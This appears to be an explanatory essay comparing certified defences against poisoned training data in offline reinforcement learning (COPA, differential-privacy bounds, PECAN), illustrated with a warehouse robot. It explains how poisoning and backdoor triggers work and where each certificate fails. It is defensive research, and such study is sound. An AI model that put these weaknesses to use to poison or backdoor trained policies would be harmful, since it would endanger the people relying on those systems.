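*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies offline reinforcement learning against poisoned data. It is easy to confuse with CROP, which has the same two lead authors and also certifies both single actions and returns. In papers on poisoning, "certified radius" means a number of corrupted records, not a distance.

COPA's guarantees cover poisoned training data but not perturbed observations, since its stated goal is to certify how the trained policy performs "in a clean environment". For example, they would cover forged delivery logs that change what a warehouse robot learns. They would not cover someone dazzling the robot's distance sensor after training, which changes what it observes while the trained network stays the same.

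### A vote among policies trained on separate logs

COPA adapts *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a defence for classifiers. The warehouse owner would split a year of logged episodes into, say, 50 parts, train one subpolicy on each, and let the 50 subpolicies vote on every action. The vote count resembles majority voting over messages, but with training sets in their place.

COPA assigns each episode to a part based only on that episode's contents. For Atari games, Wu and colleagues add up all the episode's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. Adding or removing an episode therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. If the assignment depended on an episode's place in the list, deleting one episode would move all the later ones into different parts.

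Suppose 34 subpolicies vote to stop, 12 to drive forward and 4 to turn left, and "stop" wins ties. Each corrupted subpolicy can narrow the lead of 22 by two, because "stop" loses a vote and "forward" gains one. After 11 such changes the vote is tied at 23 and the robot still stops. A twelfth change makes it drive forward. In general, the action survives

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

changes, where n₁ and n₂ are the top two vote counts and the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the forged episode may land in a different part from the original. The robot's action therefore survives 11 added or removed episodes, or 5 replaced ones.

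With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote survives at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. For Freeway, that limit was about 0.02 percent of 121,892 episodes. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each subpolicy with less data. On Breakout, a vote among 30 subpolicies averaged 58.7 points, compared with 97.6 for one policy trained on everything, although the single policy's scores varied widely.

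COPA can also add up votes over recent steps. In the paper's example, six subpolicies are tied 3–3 at the current step, so one corrupted subpolicy can change the action. Over the last seven steps the count is 36 to 6, and two corrupted subpolicies cannot change the action. This suits Freeway, where the best action rarely changes. On Breakout, adding up votes over four steps cut the average score from 58.7 to 13.5.

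### COPA's return bound

COPA bounds the return with a tree search like CROP's, but at each state it branches on the actions that could win the vote after K changes. An action can win only if it would lead every rival after the attacker gives it K extra votes and takes at most K votes from those rivals. In the example, "forward" becomes possible at K = 12 and "left" at K = 16.

Like CROP's search, this one needs a deterministic simulator. It can also be too pessimistic, because it lets the attacker corrupt different subpolicies at different steps, while a real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset. Suppose three subpolicies vote at three steps, and a different one votes against the other two each time. Corrupting any one of them can change the action at two of the steps but not all three, yet the search includes the episode in which all three actions change.

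### Limiting the influence of each record

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a trained model reveals about any one record in its data. At each training update, the algorithm draws a random sample of records and computes how each would change the network. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, then adds Gaussian noise to the total. A forged record can therefore change the update only slightly, and the noise partly hides the difference.

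Because training is random, the guarantee applies to probabilities. If a policy trained on clean data stops at some observation with probability p, then after poisoning this probability is at least

e^(−λ)(p − ω)

and at most e^λ p + ω. Here λ measures the combined influence of all the forged records, and ω is a very small allowance.

Suppose ω is negligible and each forged episode adds 0.1 to λ. If 90 percent of trained policies would stop and 10 percent would drive forward, then after ten forgeries at least 33 percent would still stop and at most 27 percent would drive forward, so stopping is certified as the majority action. With eleven forgeries, the two bounds cross and the proof fails.

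The same reasoning applies to the mean return, because it depends on the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. If returns lie between 0 and b and the clean mean is J, the mean after poisoning is at least e^(−λ)(J − bω). For a clean mean of 90, the guaranteed mean after six forged episodes is 49.

This approach also works in random environments and, for the return bound, with continuous actions, neither of which COPA's search can handle. One version covers attackers who interfere during data collection, where one change can alter the rest of an episode, and another covers attackers who edit individual stored transitions. Both cover arbitrary changes to states, actions, rewards and next states.

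The return bound still requires access to the environment. Liu and colleagues estimate the clean mean by playing 500 episodes, ten with each of 50 trained policies. They treat these as 500 independent samples, which gives an allowance for sampling error of 8.7 percent of the largest possible return. But episodes played by the same policy share its flaws, so they are not fully independent. Counting only one sample per policy would raise the allowance to 28 percent. The bound also applies only to the average return over the policies that training could produce, so a single deployed policy could do worse.

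### The numbers against COPA

The table compares the two methods at similar clean reward, using the DQN learning algorithm. The last two columns give the number of episodes that can be poisoned without changing an action.

| Game | Method | Clean reward | Mean over steps | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
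| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

The differential privacy results use the Rényi version, which bounds influence more tightly over many updates. With the standard version, whose formulas appear above, the Freeway mean falls from 58.7 to 0.7.

Liu and colleagues report that on Freeway their method guarantees at least half the return with 7.17 percent of episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA. Most of this 900-fold gap seems to come from dataset size. Liu and colleagues used 976 episodes, while the COPA figure must refer to its original 121,892, since 0.008 percent of 976 is less than one episode. Their method therefore tolerates about 70 poisoned episodes, and COPA about 10. COPA also counts an altered episode as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

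In tests on HalfCheetah, the policies did much better than the guarantee. When an attacker reversed the rewards in 10 percent of episodes, the mean return fell from 87.0 to 68.5, while the certified minimum was 48.8. When the attacker reversed them in 20 percent, the mean return was 61.0 and the certified minimum was 23.2.

### A unanimous vote that one sensor error reverses

Suppose each of the 50 subpolicies has learned to stop when the shelf is closer than a threshold between 44 and 46 centimetres. At a true distance of 40 centimetres, all 50 vote to stop, and adding or removing up to 25 training episodes would not change the action. This is the most that COPA can certify with 50 parts. If a faulty sensor reports 50 centimetres instead, all 50 vote to drive forward and the robot hits the shelf, although nobody altered the training logs. Because this vote is also unanimous, the wrong action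 has nearly the highest possible certificate too.

If the logs are split, a forged episode can affect only one subpolicy, but the subpolicies can still learn similar thresholds because they all learn the same task. Differential privacy has the same limitation, since 50 randomly trained policies can also share a threshold near 45 centimetres.

Adding up votes over time gives some unintended protection against perturbed observations. In the six-subpolicy example, one completely false observation can reduce the lead of 30 by at most 12, so no two false observations out of seven can change the action. Three can, and an attacker who perturbs every observation needs only a few steps to do so.

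### Certified observations, poisoned policy

An observation certificate takes the trained network as given. Suppose training on forged logs makes a network output "drive forward" for every reading between 20 and 60 centimetres. At a reading of 40 centimetres, that action has a certified radius of 20 centimetres, even though it causes a collision.

Poisoning can also shrink the certified radii, as *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) shows with an attack on image classifiers, including ones trained with MACER's radius loss. Certificates computed after training remain valid, so an operator would at least see that the radii are small.

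A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with perturbed observations. *PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that acts normally until a trigger appears in the observed state, then follows a second policy designed to fail. An observation certificate rules out triggers smaller than its radius. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers, and adds that certification does not stop physical triggers, such as an object placed in the scene.

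With COPA's vote, the robot instead takes the action that subpolicies trained on unforged logs would choose at the triggered observation, as long as the number of forged episodes is within the limit computed there. But those subpolicies may also choose the wrong action, as the 50 that all drove into the shelf did.

Both poisoning defences require the defender to control training. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) instead considers users who download a finished policy from an attacker who controlled all of its training. Its method checks for unusual shifts in the policy's actions, in both single-agent and multi-agent games.

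### When the logs contain false observations

A false reading in the logs is an observation error that also counts as poisoned data. COPA and differential privacy cover such errors at any size if few records contain them, but a worn sensor usually affects many records. If one of 20 robots had a faulty sensor all year, about 500 of 10,000 episodes would contain errors, while the guarantee for a unanimous vote of 50 policies holds for at most 12 altered episodes.

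Experiments on corrupted datasets often go further. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) describes a test that corrupts four elements of the transitions, drawing a new random share of transitions for each element. If each share is 30 percent, about 76 percent of transitions would have at least one corrupted element.

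Some offline methods tolerate corrupted data better than others, but this tolerance is not certified. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) reports that EDAC was especially vulnerable to corrupted observations and next states, while plain imitation of the logged actions lost only 0.4 percent of its performance on average under random corruption.

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) tested both threats together by training on corrupted data and then perturbing observations at decision time. RORL, which was designed to handle perturbed observations, failed because of the corrupted training data. The paper's method, RDT, remained stable even under large perturbations.

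Certified radii around logged readings remain useful if the owner knows how wrong the readings can be. If a reading is off by at most 4 centimetres, a radius of 12.8 centimetres around it still covers errors of up to 8.8 centimetres around the true observation. The radius does not show whether the false readings taught the policy a bad action. Checking that would require a bound on how small errors in every record affect the trained network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes work that applies interval bound propagation to training, and suggests combining such methods with voting.

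### Certifying against both threats

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) adds observation certificates to the partition vote. It trains one classifier on each part of the data, then uses bound propagation to check whether each classifier's answer stays the same for every permitted change to the input. Classifiers that fail the check abstain, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls them. The resulting certificate is deterministic, whereas earlier certificates against both poisoned data and perturbed inputs extended randomized smoothing and were probabilistic.

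Applied to the warehouse robot, suppose that for sensor errors up to 3 centimetres, 34 subpolicies provably stop, 6 provably drive forward and 10 fail the check. The action then survives

⌊(34 − 6 − 10) / 2⌋ = 9

added or removed episodes combined with any such sensor error. In the earlier example with thresholds between 44 and 46 centimetres, all 50 subpolicies pass the check for errors up to 3 centimetres, and the action survives 25 changes. For errors up to 10 centimetres, all 50 fail and there is no certificate.

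PECAN's experiments covered images and malware. It cut the average success rates of two known backdoor attacks from 90.2 to 0.7 percent and from 66.4 to 2.2 percent. *FullCert* (2024) also certifies neural networks against both poisoned training data and perturbed inputs, with deterministic guarantees, but not in reinforcement learning.

The PECAN calculation would apply to a robot's individual decisions and to teams of robots. If one forged team episode can corrupt one subpolicy of every robot, the joint action can withstand as many changes to the training data as the robot with the lowest limit can.

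One could also bound the return under both attacks by training policies with differential privacy, having them act on noisy observations, and measuring their mean return J without an attack. If ω is negligible, poisoning can lower the mean to e^(−λ)J at worst, and putting this figure into the earlier policy smoothing bound on the mean gives the combined guarantee. For the robot with a mean of 90, the smoothing bound guaranteed 45 against false observations alone. Two forged episodes that each add 0.1 to λ can lower the mean to 74, which reduces the guarantee to 22. The owner would have to measure J in the environment or estimate it from logs known to contain no forgeries, because forged rewards could inflate an off-policy estimate as well as corrupt the training.
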